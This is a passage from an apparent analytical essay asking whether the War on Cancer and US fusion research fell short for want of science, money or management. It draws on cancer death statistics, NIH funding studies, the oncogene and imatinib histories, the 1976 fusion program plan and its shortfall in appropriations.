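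An agency may also manage one kind of research well and another badly. A 1965 review found the NIH's directed programs, which included one on cancer drugs, "considerably more variable" in quality than the grants scientists had proposed themselves. A 1966 review criticized the agency for having no effective managers for such programs. If that was right, a directed program could fail at the NIH and still work elsewhere.

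Critics often treat delays and overspending as the proof of bad management, or of missing science. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, has collected records on more than 16,000 of them from 136 countries, including dams, railways and computer systems. In *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), he and the journalist Dan Gardner reported how many kept their promises:

- 47.9 percent met their budget or did better.
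- 8.5 percent met both budget and schedule.
- 0.5 percent met budget and schedule and also delivered the promised benefits.

The average cost overrun was 16 percent for roads, 39 percent for rail, 120 percent for nuclear power plants and 157 percent for the Olympic Games, which require no scientific discoveries. The planners were too optimistic, or they understated the cost to win approval, and Flyvbjerg thinks both are common. Solar power projects went over by only about 1 percent, which he attributes largely to their builders' repeating the same simple unit many times. Builders of the first machine of its kind don't have that advantage.

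An overrun is therefore poor evidence that the science was missing. From ITER's fourteen-year delay alone, for example, we can learn almost nothing about plasma physics. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that a program lacked the science it needed, and that programs lacking it always overrun. By Flyvbjerg's figures, 91.5 percent of ordinary projects also miss their budget or schedule. Learning that the program overran should therefore raise the chance that it lacked the science only to about 52 percent. Flyvbjerg's database is not a random sample, but the percentages would have to be very wrong to change that conclusion.

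The same figures weaken the argument that the managers were to blame. If nearly every large project overruns, an overrun doesn't show that this one was unusually badly run. The results of finished work are better evidence. A railway that opens late still carries trains, but if a laboratory's machine works as specified and doesn't produce the expected effect, the trouble is probably in the science.

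### Success of another kind

Vincent DeVita, a former director of the National Cancer Institute, denies that the cancer program fell short. In a 2005 interview quoted on the institute's history page, *National Cancer Act of 1971*, he said that the War on Cancer "did everything it was supposed to do" and that "every benchmark of the mandate has been hit". He said it had supported basic research and set up programs to apply the results. He added that new cases and deaths had been falling since 1990, and that patients suffered much less than in 1971.

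DeVita judged the program by the law rather than by Nixon's talk of a cure, which is reasonable, since Congress voted for the law. But that doesn't show how much of the improvement the program caused, and deaths also fell for other reasons, including less smoking.

Other defenders point to benefits beyond cancer. In the Journal of the National Cancer Institute's anniversary collection, Samuel Broder, then the institute's director, credited the Act with helping to create the American biotechnology industry. Frank Rauscher, who had run the institute in the early 1970s, listed contributions to the understanding of AIDS, autoimmune disease and organ transplantation. Kennedy said researchers had identified the AIDS virus quickly because they already had the knowledge and tools. These claims are plausible, but none shows what would have happened without the program.

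*Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) presents a way to measure the effect of NIH funding on private inventions. A simple correlation would overstate that effect because the NIH tends to fund promising areas, where companies might have patented more anyway.

Their solution relies on how the agency chooses grants. About 180 committees, each covering a scientific topic, score the applications. Each of the 27 institutes and centers, most of which cover a disease or part of the body, then funds its applications in order of rank until its money runs out. Applications just above and just below the cutoff are about equally good, so which ones get funded is close to random.

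Suppose research on cell signaling in cancer has ten applications very close to the cutoff in one year. On average, five would get funded. If seven do, the area has received two grants' worth of extra money for reasons that have little to do with its promise. The economists called this windfall funding and used it to estimate how many more patents companies later obtained in the areas that received it. They counted all related private patents, including those that didn't cite NIH research, so that a gain for one company at another's expense would cancel out.

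An extra $10 million in NIH funding produced 2.7 additional private patents, or about one for every two or three grants. Sampat, one of the four economists, and Myers both give the figure as 2.3 in later summaries. Half of the patents were for diseases the money wasn't meant for. Myers's slides also report that each dollar of NIH funding led to between $0.40 and $1.70 of drug revenue in present value. Revenue is only a rough measure of health benefits, since a drug's price may not reflect how much it helps patients.

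This is strong evidence that spillovers are large. It also gives some support to people who want bigger budgets, because applications near the cutoff are the ones that a little more money would fund. It doesn't show what a sudden doubling of the budget would achieve, because a few grants won by luck don't raise scientists' pay or greatly increase the number of postdocs in a field.

### Whether such a program can fail

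The obvious objection to judging programs by their spillovers is that no program could then fail. If a government gives a billion dollars to capable scientists, they will discover something, and the program's defenders can decide afterwards that this was what mattered. A program that misses its goal may still produce something valuable, but the people who led it shouldn't be asked to lead the next one.

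The best reply is to compare the spillovers with those of ordinary funding. Azoulay and his colleagues estimate that a billion dollars of NIH grants, awarded without any promise of a cure, leads to about 270 private patents. A targeted biomedical program could have an impressive list of achievements and still fail this test by producing fewer patents for the same money.

Economists have made some comparisons of this kind, mostly of individual grants. Li, Azoulay and Sampat found that 31 percent of NIH grants led to an article that a private patent later cited. *NIH funding helps generate private-sector patents* (2017) reports that they found no significant difference between basic and applied grants in how often the grants helped to generate patents. According to Sampat, whether the scientist or the agency had chosen the topic also made no clear difference. Myers found that grants on set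 topics were more productive, but the advantage disappeared once he allowed for differences between scientists and fields.

There is much less evidence on large programs. Sampat notes that economists have done little empirical work on the War on Cancer or similar programs. One exception is Rezaei and Yao's 2025 study of the BRAIN Initiative, the US counterpart of the Human Brain Project. *Venture Capital Response to Government-Funded Basic Science* compares the change in investment in neurotechnology startups with the change among startups that the program should not have affected. The neurotechnology companies became more likely to get venture capital, raised larger sums at higher valuations and gave their investors more successful exits. This suggests that the program did cause spillovers, but the study compares it with having no program, not with spending the same money on ordinary grants.

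A reviewer raised the same problem with *The NIH BRAIN Initiative's Impacts in Systems and Computational Neuroscience, 2014-2023*, a favorable summary of the program's first ten years. Expert panels had picked the projects, so the work's high impact might reflect good selection rather than anything special about the initiative. The reviewer guessed that this worry was unfounded but wanted a comparison with other funded grants.

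If targeted and ordinary grants produce similar spillovers, as the studies of individual grants suggest, then spillovers are a good reason to fund research but not to organize it as a crash program. Defenders can answer that the ordinary grants were never available, because politicians will pay for a war on cancer but not for cell biology. The NIH's history gives them some support. In 1955 Congress renamed the National Microbiological Institute the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, which both Congress and campaigners expected to bring in more money. In a story Sampat repeats, a congressman had asked, "Whoever died of microbiology?" But a popular name may not protect a budget for long. By Kennedy's figures, the cancer institute was losing ground in the program's second decade while the rest of the NIH grew.

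## Did the War on Cancer fall short for want of biology?

Mary Lasker, the philanthropist who did most to bring about the National Cancer Act, thought medical scientists were too slow to try their discoveries on patients. Her husband had died of cancer in 1952. By the late 1960s federal research budgets were growing more slowly, and she had lost her main allies in Washington. Her new plan came partly from a book by the physician Solomon Garb, who wanted the government to make a cure for cancer a national goal, as it had with putting a man into orbit (Rettig, *Cancer Crusade*, 1977). Lasker, Garb and Sidney Farber helped form the committee behind the 1969 newspaper advertisement to Nixon, which proposed conquering cancer by 1976, the country's 200th birthday.

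Lasker also persuaded Senator Ralph Yarborough to set up the Panel of Consultants on the Conquest of Cancer, and had a large say in choosing its members. Half were doctors and scientists, with Farber as co-chairman. The rest included several prominent Republican businessmen, whose presence would help head off opposition from the Nixon administration. One of them, Benno Schmidt, became chairman. In the summer of 1970, while the panel was at work, both houses of Congress unanimously adopted a resolution calling for the conquest of cancer by 1976. Rettig noted that nobody in Congress, the National Cancer Institute or the panel called the goal preposterous, and that scientists were silent too.

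The panel reported in December 1970 that recent advances had opened up far more promising areas for research than ever before. In effect, it was claiming that the science was ready, and almost nobody tested that claim. Rettig thought it would have been easy to find medical scientists who disagreed. He also pointed out that people could have said prospects had never been better just as truthfully in 1966 or 1976 as in 1971. The administration decided not to dispute the claim. Scientists who opposed the bill talked about the limits of knowledge, but they offered anecdotes rather than a detailed critique, and they put most of their effort into the fight over who would run the program.

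### What Congress changed

The panel wanted an independent cancer agency, which Senator Edward Kennedy compared to NASA. Most medical scientists opposed the idea because they feared it would start to break up the NIH. The campaign was losing momentum in the spring of 1971 until Ann Landers, whose advice column ran in newspapers across the country, took up the cause.

The final law was a compromise. The National Cancer Institute stayed inside the NIH, but the president now appointed its director, and the institute sent its budget request straight to the White House budget office. The NIH could comment on the request but not change it. Congress also authorized fifteen new cancer centers and revived a neglected cancer control program to bring known methods of prevention, diagnosis and treatment into wider use.

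The table gives Rettig's budget figures. The National Institute of General Medical Sciences was the part of the NIH most closely identified with basic research.

| Fiscal year | National Cancer Institute | Its share of NIH research budget | General Medical Sciences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | $233 million | 19.7% | $160 million |
| 1972 | $379 million | 25.8% | $173 million |
| 1973 | $492 million | 28.7% | $183 million |
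| 1974 | $527 million | 30.2% | $168 million |
| 1975 | $692 million | 33.8% | $187 million |
| 1976 | $762 million | 34.6% | $187 million |

Prices rose by about 40 percent over those five years, so the cancer institute's budget more than doubled in real terms while the basic research institute lost purchasing power. The cancer institute also funded a good deal of basic biology, which probably made up for some of that loss.

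It is hard to argue from these figures that the early program was short of money. The panel had asked for $800 million to $1 billion a year by fiscal 1976. Congress provided close to the lower amount, although inflation had by then reduced the money's value by more than a quarter.

### The search for a cancer virus

One of the program's largest bets, that viruses caused cancer in people, was older than the Act. In 1911 the pathologist Peyton Rous showed that a virus could pass a tumor from one chicken to another, and in the 1950s researchers found several viruses that gave mice leukemia. In the same decade a vaccine brought polio under control. If viruses also caused human leukemia, and perhaps most other cancers, a vaccine might prevent those too.

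The institute began a leukemia virus program in 1964 and later widened it into the Special Virus Cancer Program. According to MIT News' *In cancer research, a winding road to discovery*, it spent more than $6.5 billion in 2017 dollars on cancer viruses over 15 years, more than the Human Genome Project later cost.

Carl Baker, who led the work and then ran the whole institute until 1972, wanted central direction. Baker's *An Administrative History of the National Cancer Institute's Viruses and Cancer Programs* describes how his staff drew up a systems plan and carried it out mainly through contracts. A contract lets the institute decide what research it wants and pay someone to do it, whereas a grant funds research that scientists propose themselves.

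Baker didn't think the institute should wait for proof that a human cancer virus existed. People were dying, so he wanted to prepare for every step from finding the virus to mass-producing a vaccine. The historian Robin Scheffler told the Cancer History Project that the program was like "building a rocket for a planet people couldn't agree was even out there". He had searched scientific papers, annual reports and congressional testimony for a discovery that justified spending so much, and found none.

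This is a good example of many research routes sharing one assumption. The contractors could study different viruses, but nearly all were looking for an infection. One team surveyed cancer patients for adenoviruses, a common family of viruses that can cause tumors in hamsters, and found nothing. A member recalls in *Steve Oroszlan* that the team then moved on to another family.

By 1973 other scientists were complaining so much that the institute's advisory board appointed a committee, under Norton Zinder of Rockefeller University, to review the program. Its March 1974 report harshly criticized the program's management, according to The Cancer Letter's *Zinder Report Asks VCP To Switch Most Research To Grants*. Contracts were renewed almost automatically, and most of the people who reviewed them also held generous contracts of their own. Until June 1973, these reviewers had often sat on the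 committees that reviewed their own work.

The money also went to relatively few laboratories. In fiscal 1972 the program distributed $42 million through 131 contracts, an average of about $320,000 each, compared with about $70,000 for the institute's other virology grants. Zinder's committee was sure that the same money would have accomplished much more if many more laboratories could have competed for it.

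The committee still thought that viruses probably caused some human cancers and that the institute was spending about the right amount on studying them, but it objected to the goal of a vaccine. Rettig reports that the committee considered polio a poor comparison because researchers knew so little about how cancer worked.

The poor management clearly did some harm, but better managers could not have found a virus that causes most human cancer, because there isn't one. Viruses cause about one case in six, according to MIT News, and those cases involve several different viruses.

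The vaccine against one of those viruses, hepatitis B, became a great success, though some of the country's best virologists had doubted it. In 1978 Arthur Upton, then the institute's director, brought together a group of eminent scientists to take stock. According to Scheffler, David Baltimore, who had shared a Nobel Prize for work on tumor viruses, argued that nobody could develop a useful vaccine against hepatitis B, a suspected cause of liver cancer, without knowing how the virus caused the disease. Baruch Blumberg, who had won a Nobel Prize for discovering the virus, answered that people developed vaccines without such knowledge all the time. Baltimore then said that preventing liver cancer in Africa would not fulfill the institute's duty to deal with cancer in the United States.

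Blumberg was right about the vaccine, which has become one of the most valuable ways to prevent cancer worldwide. It worked before anyone could fully explain why, as limes did against scurvy.

### How the search undid its own premise

In 1969 Robert Huebner and George Todaro, two of the institute's scientists, proposed a different way for viruses to cause cancer. As *Kirsten Ras oncogene* explains, they suggested that animals inherit dormant viral genes, including some that can turn a normal cell into a tumor cell. Chemicals, radiation or aging might activate these genes. This would explain why people don't seem to catch cancer from one another.

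Harold Varmus and Michael Bishop tested the idea in San Francisco, using Rous's chicken virus. The virus stores its genes as RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, and makes DNA copies of them when it infects a cell. Another researcher, Peter Vogt, had isolated mutants of the virus that could multiply but no longer caused tumors. Their RNA was about 15 percent shorter, so the missing stretch probably contained the cancer-causing gene. Varmus (1989), in *Retroviruses and Oncogenes I*, his Nobel lecture, describes the experiment:

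1. The team made radioactive DNA copies of the complete virus's genes.
2. They mixed the copies with RNA from a mutant. Copies of the genes that the two viruses shared stuck to this RNA, and the team removed them. The DNA left over came almost entirely from the cancer-causing gene.
3. They mixed this leftover DNA with DNA from healthy birds. It would stick only if the birds had a matching gene.

It stuck to DNA from healthy chickens, as Huebner and Todaro would have predicted. But it also stuck to DNA from quail, ducks and even emus, which are only distantly related to chickens. The virus's other genes had no close match outside chickens. If an ancient infection had put the cancer gene into all these birds, the rest of the virus should have been there too.

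Varmus and his colleagues concluded that the gene belonged to the birds and that the virus had picked up a slightly altered copy. The gene had survived for at least 100 million years, so it presumably did something useful. Biologists later found versions of it in people, insects and sponges. By 1989 this research had led them to more than forty normal genes that can cause cancer when altered. The altered genes are called oncogenes.

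Research on viruses later showed that the causes of cancer often lie in people's own genes, but nobody knew this in 1971. Researchers also had no way of cloning a gene or reading its sequence quickly, so even a scientist who had guessed the answer would have struggled to prove it.

Defenders of the virus program count this discovery as its main achievement. MIT News calls it a direct result of the program's funding. Scheffler and Aviles argue in a 2022 article, summarized by the MIT STS Program, that the virus program's own work undermined the theory it started from. Baker quotes James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, calling the program's reputation as a failure an "unfair public misconception".

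Baker was defending his own record, but Scheffler has no such interest and thinks the discovery would otherwise have come much later. The case is weaker when the program is compared with other ways of spending the same money. Zinder's committee thought open competition would have produced more, and Varmus described an informal group of Californian laboratories that met about every six weeks to share results, which doesn't sound much like a centrally planned program.

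### From an odd chromosome to a drug

The virus research also helped produce one of the most successful cancer drugs, imatinib. Its history began in 1960, when Peter Nowell and David Hungerford noticed an unusually small chromosome in the cancer cells of people with chronic myeloid leukemia, a blood cancer. In 1971 still no one knew what the chromosome did. Two years later Janet Rowley, at the University of Chicago, used new staining methods to show that chromosomes 9 and 22 had exchanged pieces.

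In the early 1980s researchers found that the exchange moved a gene called ABL, which they already knew from a virus that causes leukemia in mice. On its new chromosome, ABL joins part of another gene, BCR. The combined gene makes an enzyme that is permanently switched on and constantly signals the cell to divide. The enzyme is a tyrosine kinase, which attaches phosphate to the amino acid tyrosine in other proteins. Biologists had first recognized this type of enzyme while studying tumor viruses, and the gene that Varmus and Bishop studied makes one too. In 1990 researchers showed that the combined gene could cause a similar leukemia in mice.

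Meanwhile, chemists at the Swiss company Ciba-Geigy, which later became part of Novartis, were making compounds to block such enzymes. The oncologist Brian Druker and his colleagues reported in 1996 that one of these compounds killed leukemia cells with the abnormal enzyme and spared most normal cells. They began giving it to patients in 1998. *Efficacy and Safety of a Specific Inhibitor of the BCR-ABL Tyrosine Kinase in Chronic Myeloid Leukemia* (Druker et al., 2001) reported that blood counts returned to normal in 53 of the 54 patients who took at least 300 milligrams a day. US regulators approved the drug in May 2001.

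Researchers took about 30 years to learn what the odd chromosome did and show that it could cause the disease. Once they knew which enzyme to block, the remaining work was much more like engineering, and imatinib went from its first patient to approval in three years. A sponsor with unlimited money could not have ordered the drug in 1971, because nobody knew the enzyme existed. The money could have paid for more research on chromosomes, but the sponsor would have had no particular reason to favor this chromosome over many other leads.

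Chronic myeloid leukemia was also an unusually easy target. A single abnormal enzyme drives its early stage, whereas most cancers have several faults and often become resistant to drugs that block only one. The disease accounts for only about one in 200 new cancers in the United States. *Cancer Genes* (Vogt, 2026) credits research on tumor viruses with defining several oncogenes that became the basis of successful drugs, but none of these drugs is the general cure that Nixon asked for.

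### Whether the country was losing

The cancer death rate kept rising after the 1976 anniversary. Critics began calling the campaign a "medical Vietnam", as Scheffler recalled in KFF Health News' *The War on Cancer at 50*.

The best-known criticism came from John Bailar, a biostatistician who had worked at the National Cancer Institute. In *Progress against Cancer?*, Bailar and Smith (1986) argued that the best single measure of progress was the age-adjusted death rate, which removes the effect of an aging population. That rate rose 8.7 percent between 1962 and 1982. They acknowledged progress against several uncommon cancers but concluded that "we are losing the war against cancer" and wanted to shift research from treatment to prevention.

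Eleven years later, Bailar and Gornik (1997) returned to the question in *Cancer Undefeated*. The cancer death rate was 6 percent higher in 1994 than in 1970, but it had fallen by 1 percent since 1991. They attributed the decline mostly to less smoking and earlier detection, and called the effect of new treatments on deaths "largely disappointing".

That small decline was the start of a long one. According to the American Cancer Society's *Cancer Statistics, 2026*, the death rate fell 34 percent between its 1991 peak and 2023, which meant about 4.8 million fewer deaths than if it had stayed at the peak. Five-year survival, adjusted for deaths from other causes, rose from 49 percent of patients in the mid-1970s to 70 percent of those diagnosed between 2015 and 2021. The society still expected about 626,000 Americans to die of cancer in 2026.

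The survival figures are a less reliable measure of progress, though they look more encouraging. Suppose a man will die of a slow cancer at 70, whatever his doctors do. He counts as a five-year survivor if a screening test finds the cancer when he is 63, but not if his doctors find it when he is 67. Screening also finds some tumors that would never have caused trouble, and those patients count as survivors too.

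The death rate is a better measure because earlier diagnosis alone can't lower it, but it responds slowly. Lung cancer usually appears decades after people start smoking. Cigarettes smoked long before Congress passed the Act therefore caused many of the deaths in Bailar and Smith's figures. Even an excellent research program could not have done much about those deaths by 1982.

*Bounds in Competing Risks Models and the War on Cancer*, by the economists Honoré and Lleras-Muney (2006), points out another difficulty. Deaths from heart disease fell sharply after 1970, and people who escape one disease may die of another. In a hypothetical group of 100 elderly smokers, 60 would die of heart attacks and 40 of cancer. New heart drugs then save 20 of the 60, but those 20 go on to develop cancer. If cancer treatment hasn't changed, cancer deaths rise from 40 to 60. If doctors have also learned to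 cure a third of the cancers, cancer deaths stay at 40 even though treatment has improved.

Adjusting for age doesn't solve this, because people of the same age differ in how vulnerable they are, and smoking makes both heart disease and cancer more likely. Nobody can observe when a man who died of a heart attack would have died of cancer, so the economists could only calculate a range of possible answers. Under the assumptions they preferred, progress against cancer had been considerably greater than the usual statistics suggested.

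*An Economic Evaluation of the War on Cancer* (Lakdawalla et al., 2010) estimated that longer survival between 1988 and 2000 gave American cancer patients 23 million extra years of life. It valued these years at about $1.9 trillion, or roughly $82,000 each, based on estimates of what people would pay to live longer. Drug companies and health care providers received between 5 and 19 percent of that value, and patients kept the rest.

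Some of those extra years may come from earlier diagnosis rather than longer lives. The total is so large that cancer research could have been worth its cost even if it produced only a small part of it. But the estimate covers all the gains in survival, whoever was responsible, so it doesn't measure how much the Act added.

### What brought the death rate down

Goddard and colleagues estimated, using statistical models, that advances in prevention, screening, and treatment averted 5.94 million American deaths from five common cancers between 1975 and 2020 (*Estimation of Cancer Deaths Averted From Prevention, Screening, and Treatment Efforts, 1975-2020*, 2024).

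| Cancer | Deaths averted | Due to prevention or screening | Due to treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung | 3.45 million | 98% | 2% |
| Breast | 1.03 million | 25% | 75% |
| Colorectal | 0.94 million | 79% | 21% |
| Prostate | 0.36 million | 56% | 44% |
| Cervical | 0.16 million | 100% | 0% |
| All five | 5.94 million | 80% | 20% |

The total is higher than the American Cancer Society's 4.8 million, even though it covers fewer cancers, because the two studies make different comparisons. The society compared actual deaths with the number expected if the death rate had stayed at its 1991 peak. Goddard and her colleagues started in 1975 and used a scenario in which people had not cut back on smoking.

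Reduced smoking accounts for almost all the averted lung cancer deaths in the table, and these alone make up more than half of the total averted. Researchers had linked smoking to lung cancer by 1950, and the US Surgeon General confirmed the link in 1964. Doctors had used the Pap test, which finds early changes in the cervix, since the 1940s. Neither advance depended on the discovery of oncogenes. Some of the treatment gains didn't either, since doctors had developed many chemotherapy combinations largely by trial and error. Therefore, probably far fewer than a fifth of the averted deaths required biology that was unknown in 1971.

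These estimates warrant some caution. Several of the researchers worked at the National Cancer Institute, and Goddard led its cancer control division, which has an interest in prevention and screening. The five cancers cause only about half of US cancer deaths, and the study left out leukemias and lymphomas, where drugs have made a great difference.

The figure for prostate screening is particularly doubtful. *How vision and leadership shaped the U.S. National Cancer Institute's 50-year journey* (Kaluzny and O'Brien, 2020) reports that a large trial begun in 1991 found no significant effect of screening on prostate cancer deaths. The same trial found that screening cut colorectal cancer deaths by 26 percent. Removing prostate screening from the table would lower the total by only about 0.2 million, which would not change the overall result.

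### What the program could have done sooner

If most of the gains needed no new biology, the program might have saved more lives by acting earlier on what people already knew, but it was slow to do so. Congress authorized spending on cancer control but did not require it, and public health leaders had to campaign for the funds. Rettig puts the control program's first budget, in fiscal 1973, at $5 million, about 1 percent of the institute's appropriation. It rose to $34 million the next year.

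Tobacco got little attention from the White House. In November 1973 the institute's advisory board passed a resolution calling smoking a prime factor in the rise of lung cancer, and asked for publicity. Four months later The Cancer Letter reported that the White House had lost or overlooked the resolution. The board tried again that summer with a resolution that blamed cigarettes for 70,000 American deaths a year and asked for new laws, according to The Cancer Letter (1974). In the 1980s the institute published goals for cutting cancer deaths by as much as half, with tobacco as one of the main targets. Kaluzny and O'Brien judge that the effort to meet those goals was too small to have much effect on smoking rates.

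An article on Bunk argues that the search for a vaccine took time away from work on the environmental, behavioral and social causes of cancer. That is plausible, but the institute could not have solved the tobacco problem just by moving money between programs, because it had no power to tax cigarettes or ban smoking in offices. Politicians made those decisions, and many found it easier to vote for research than to take on the tobacco companies.

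The neglect of prevention is the strongest evidence for blaming management, if management includes the choice of what to work on. The unfair contract reviews wasted some research money, but neglecting prevention probably led to far more deaths. This also differs from the usual complaint about crash programs, because better leadership would have meant spending less effort on the search for a breakthrough.

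A lack of scientific knowledge does explain why the War on Cancer failed to produce a cure. In 1977, after the institute's budget had more than tripled, Benno Schmidt told the president that "we are, in truth, profoundly ignorant about the real nature of cancer". He was sure that scientists could solve the problem but said nobody could predict "when or at what cost". Schmidt had chaired the panel that promised so much in 1970, so he had good reason to report success if he could. The history of imatinib suggests that he was right about the timing. Basic research filled some of the gaps, but the first drugs designed using that knowledge arrived around the end of the century. The lack of knowledge explains much less well why so many people kept dying of lung cancer.

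The discovery of oncogenes supports the view that the program succeeded in another way, but it is hard to say how much the Act sped up such progress. In *Nixon's War on Cancer*, from the Seattle cancer center Fred Hutch, the deputy director says the center would not exist without the Act. But a former president of the center recalls that its founder was already close to getting federal money through an older program.

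The Cancer Moonshot of 2016, led by Vice President Joe Biden, aimed to make ten years of progress in five, and Congress authorized $1.8 billion for it over seven years. Nobody could have checked whether it met that goal, because there is no agreed way to measure a year of progress. In 2022, as president, Biden set a much clearer target, which was to cut the age-adjusted cancer death rate by at least half over 25 years. That would require the rate to fall by about 2.7 percent a year, roughly twice its average pace since 1991.

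## Was fusion short of money or of physics?

Cancer researchers in 1971 did not know what went wrong inside a cancer cell, whereas fusion researchers already knew which nuclei they wanted to fuse and how much energy each reaction would release. Since 1955 they had also known roughly how hot and dense the fuel had to be and how well it had to hold its heat. If any of the three programs lacked only money, it was probably fusion. Many fusion researchers think it did lack only money, and they can point to a budget that US planners published in 1976 and that Congress never came close to providing.

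### What the fuel has to do

Atomic nuclei carry a positive charge, so they repel each other and fuse only when they collide fast enough to get very close. Deuterium and tritium fuse more readily than other fuels, but even they work best above 100 million degrees Celsius. Contact with a solid container would cool the fuel at once, so physicists have developed two main ways to confine it without one.

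Magnetic confinement works because charged particles spiral along magnetic field lines and rarely cross them. A strong field can therefore hold a thin plasma away from the walls, ideally for minutes at a time. The most successful design, and the one ITER uses, is the tokamak, a doughnut-shaped chamber from the Soviet Union. Laboratories around the world copied it after Soviet physicists announced excellent results in the late 1960s.

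Laser fusion instead squeezes a tiny pellet of fuel to an enormous density. The fuel has to burn in about a ten-billionth of a second, before it flies apart. At the National Ignition Facility (NIF) in California, the lasers fire at a small cylinder around the pellet, and the cylinder gives off x-rays that compress the fuel (*National Ignition Facility surpasses long-awaited fusion milestone*, Physics Today, 2022).

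The British engineer John Lawson worked out in 1955 what either kind of plasma must achieve. *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2021) explains his reasoning. He began with an ideal plasma that loses heat only as radiation. The heat from fusion and the heat lost to radiation both rise with the square of the density, so only temperature determines which is greater. Below about 50 million degrees, or 4.3 kiloelectronvolts (keV), the plasma radiates more heat than fusion puts back.

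Real plasmas also leak heat. In a steady plasma, the heating has to equal the leak. The heating comes from the external heaters and from the fifth of the fusion power that stays in the plasma with the helium. If we ignore radiation, this gives:

(0.2 + 1/Q) × fusion power = 3nT / τ

Here n is the density, T the temperature and τ the energy confinement time, and both sides are per unit of volume. Fusion power depends on the temperature and on the square of the density, so at a fixed temperature the required triple product is proportional to 1 / (0.2 + 1/Q). If breakeven (Q = 1) requires one unit, then Q = 10 requires four, Q = 20 requires 4.8, and a plasma that needs no external heating requires six.

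Q can mislead people about how far physicists still have to go, because raising it tenfold, from 1 to 10, takes only four times the triple product. Wurzel and Hsu estimate that practical power will probably require a Q of at least 20 for magnetic fusion and 100 for laser fusion.

These requirements are called the Lawson criteria, in the plural because temperature has its own threshold. Higher density can make up for a shorter confinement time, but neither density nor confinement time can make up for the wrong temperature. Wurzel and Hsu (2025), in *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, therefore warn readers to check the temperature behind any claimed triple product. In their tables, a NIF shot in August 2017 had a slightly higher triple product than one in August 2021, but the later shot released about 25 times as much energy, mainly because its fuel was more than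 twice as hot.

### How far the machines have come

The table shows some of the tokamak results that Wurzel and Hsu collected. PLT and the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor (TFTR) were at Princeton, Alcator C was at MIT, and the Joint European Torus (JET) was in England.

| Machine | Date | Triple product (10¹⁸ keV s/m³) | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-3 | 1969 | 0.02 | |
| PLT | 1976 | 3.2 | |
| Alcator C | 1984 | 120 | |
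| TFTR | May 1994 | 530 | 0.28 |
| TFTR | February 1995 | 790 | 0.16 |
| JET | October 1997 | about 470 | 0.63 |
| JET | December 2021 | 220 | 0.38 |
| ITER (projected) | 2039 | 7,400 | 10 |

Between 1969 and 1995 the best triple product rose about 40,000-fold, doubling roughly every 20 months. No tokamak has beaten the 1995 figure. JET set records for the total energy from one experiment, with 59 megajoules in 2021 and 69 in 2023, at a Q of 0.33 and 0.37, but its operators were rehearsing long pulses for ITER and weren't trying to raise Q. The plateau is some evidence that fusion was short of money, because it began when governments stopped building much larger machines.

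NIF's progress came later and much more suddenly. Its Q was 0.01 in 2013 and 0.03 in 2017, then jumped to 0.69 in August 2021 and passed breakeven in December 2022. By April 2025 it had reached 4.13, and eight shots had exceeded breakeven.

The December 2022 shot also shows how much Q leaves out. According to Physics World's *National Ignition Facility demonstrates net fusion energy gain in world first*, it released 3.15 megajoules. The lasers had delivered about 2.05 megajoules to the target, so Q was 1.5. But the lasers need about 300 megajoules of electricity for each shot, the American Institute of Physics reported at the time, so the fusion energy was only about 1 percent of the electricity used. Another common figure for the electricity is 422 megajoules, which would make it 0.75 percent. Even the 8.6 megajoules released in April 2025 was less than 3 percent of the 300 megajoules needed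 for a shot.

A power plant would use more efficient lasers. Suppose they turned 10 percent of their electricity into light, so that a two-megajoule pulse took 20 megajoules of electricity. If the plant converted 40 percent of its heat into electricity, it would need a Q of 25 just to power its lasers. At a Q of 100, it would generate 80 megajoules of electricity per pulse, leaving 60 to run its other equipment and to sell.

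### The plan of 1976

The 1973 oil crisis made Congress much more interested in fusion. In July 1976, the U.S. Energy Research and Development Administration's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* described five possible programs, called Logics. The planners left the choice to the politicians. Each program aimed at a demonstration reactor, a plant that would make electricity and be close enough to a commercial design for industry to copy.

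| Program | Demonstration reactor | Cost from fiscal 1978 (1978 dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| I. Level-of-effort research | Perhaps never | No total given |
| II. Moderately expanding | Early 21st century | $16.2 billion |
| III. Aggressive | 1998 | $15.5 billion |
| IV. Accelerated | 1993 | $14.8 billion |
| V. Maximum effective effort | About 1990 | $20.1 billion |

Up to a point, a faster program looked slightly cheaper because it would pay staff and running costs for fewer years. Program V would have cost more mainly because it included many more machines built in parallel. Its budget for building alternatives to the tokamak was $4.9 billion, compared with $2.0 billion in program IV.

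The planners worked out program III in the most detail. TFTR would start in 1981, followed by a test reactor in 1985, an experimental power reactor in 1991 and the demonstration reactor in 1998. Annual spending would peak at just over $1 billion in 1995.

Congress adopted a similar timetable in the *Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act of 1980*. The law called for an engineering device with a burning plasma by 1990 and a demonstration plant "at the turn of the twenty-first century". Congress found that progress was "limited by the funds made available rather than technical barriers", and that the program's budget would have to double within seven years, not counting inflation. But in the same law it told the energy secretary to speed up research in areas where a lack of knowledge was holding fusion back.

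Congress did not provide the money. *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program* (Rowberg 2000) lists each year's appropriations. The table below compares program III with some of Rowberg's figures, converted to 1978 dollars using his inflation adjustments.

| Fiscal year | Program III | Appropriated |
|---|---|---|
| 1978 | $410 million | $325 million |
| 1982 | $755 million | $322 million |
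| 1986 | $794 million | $231 million |
| 1990 | $746 million | $173 million |
| 1995 | $1,041 million | $168 million |
| 1998 | $654 million | $99 million |
| Total, 1978–98 | $15.5 billion | $4.5 billion |

The program received 29 percent of what the planners had asked for. The budget was also well below the $506 million that the slower program II would have spent in 1986. In fiscal 1988, Congress provided $335 million. Even before adjusting for inflation, that was less than in fiscal 1981, the first budget after the 1980 law.

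Stephen Dean, who had chaired the planning committee in 1976, blamed politics. In *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program* (Dean, 2004), he recalled that President Carter signed the law just as the energy crisis was ending, and that the government never carried out its provisions. No major new machine followed TFTR. Congress cut the fusion budget by about a third in fiscal 1996, ordered TFTR closed and took the United States out of ITER in 1998. The country rejoined in 2003.

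Researchers kept offering new target dates, which also depended on money. In *A Plan for the Development of Magnetic Fusion Energy* (1990), the heads of five US fusion centers thought a demonstration reactor could run by 2020 if annual budgets rose to about $600 million by the mid-1990s. They estimated that the country had spent about $11 billion so far, while the 1976 planners had expected the whole job to cost $36 billion, both in 1990 dollars. The budget reached $373 million in fiscal 1995 and then fell to $244 million.

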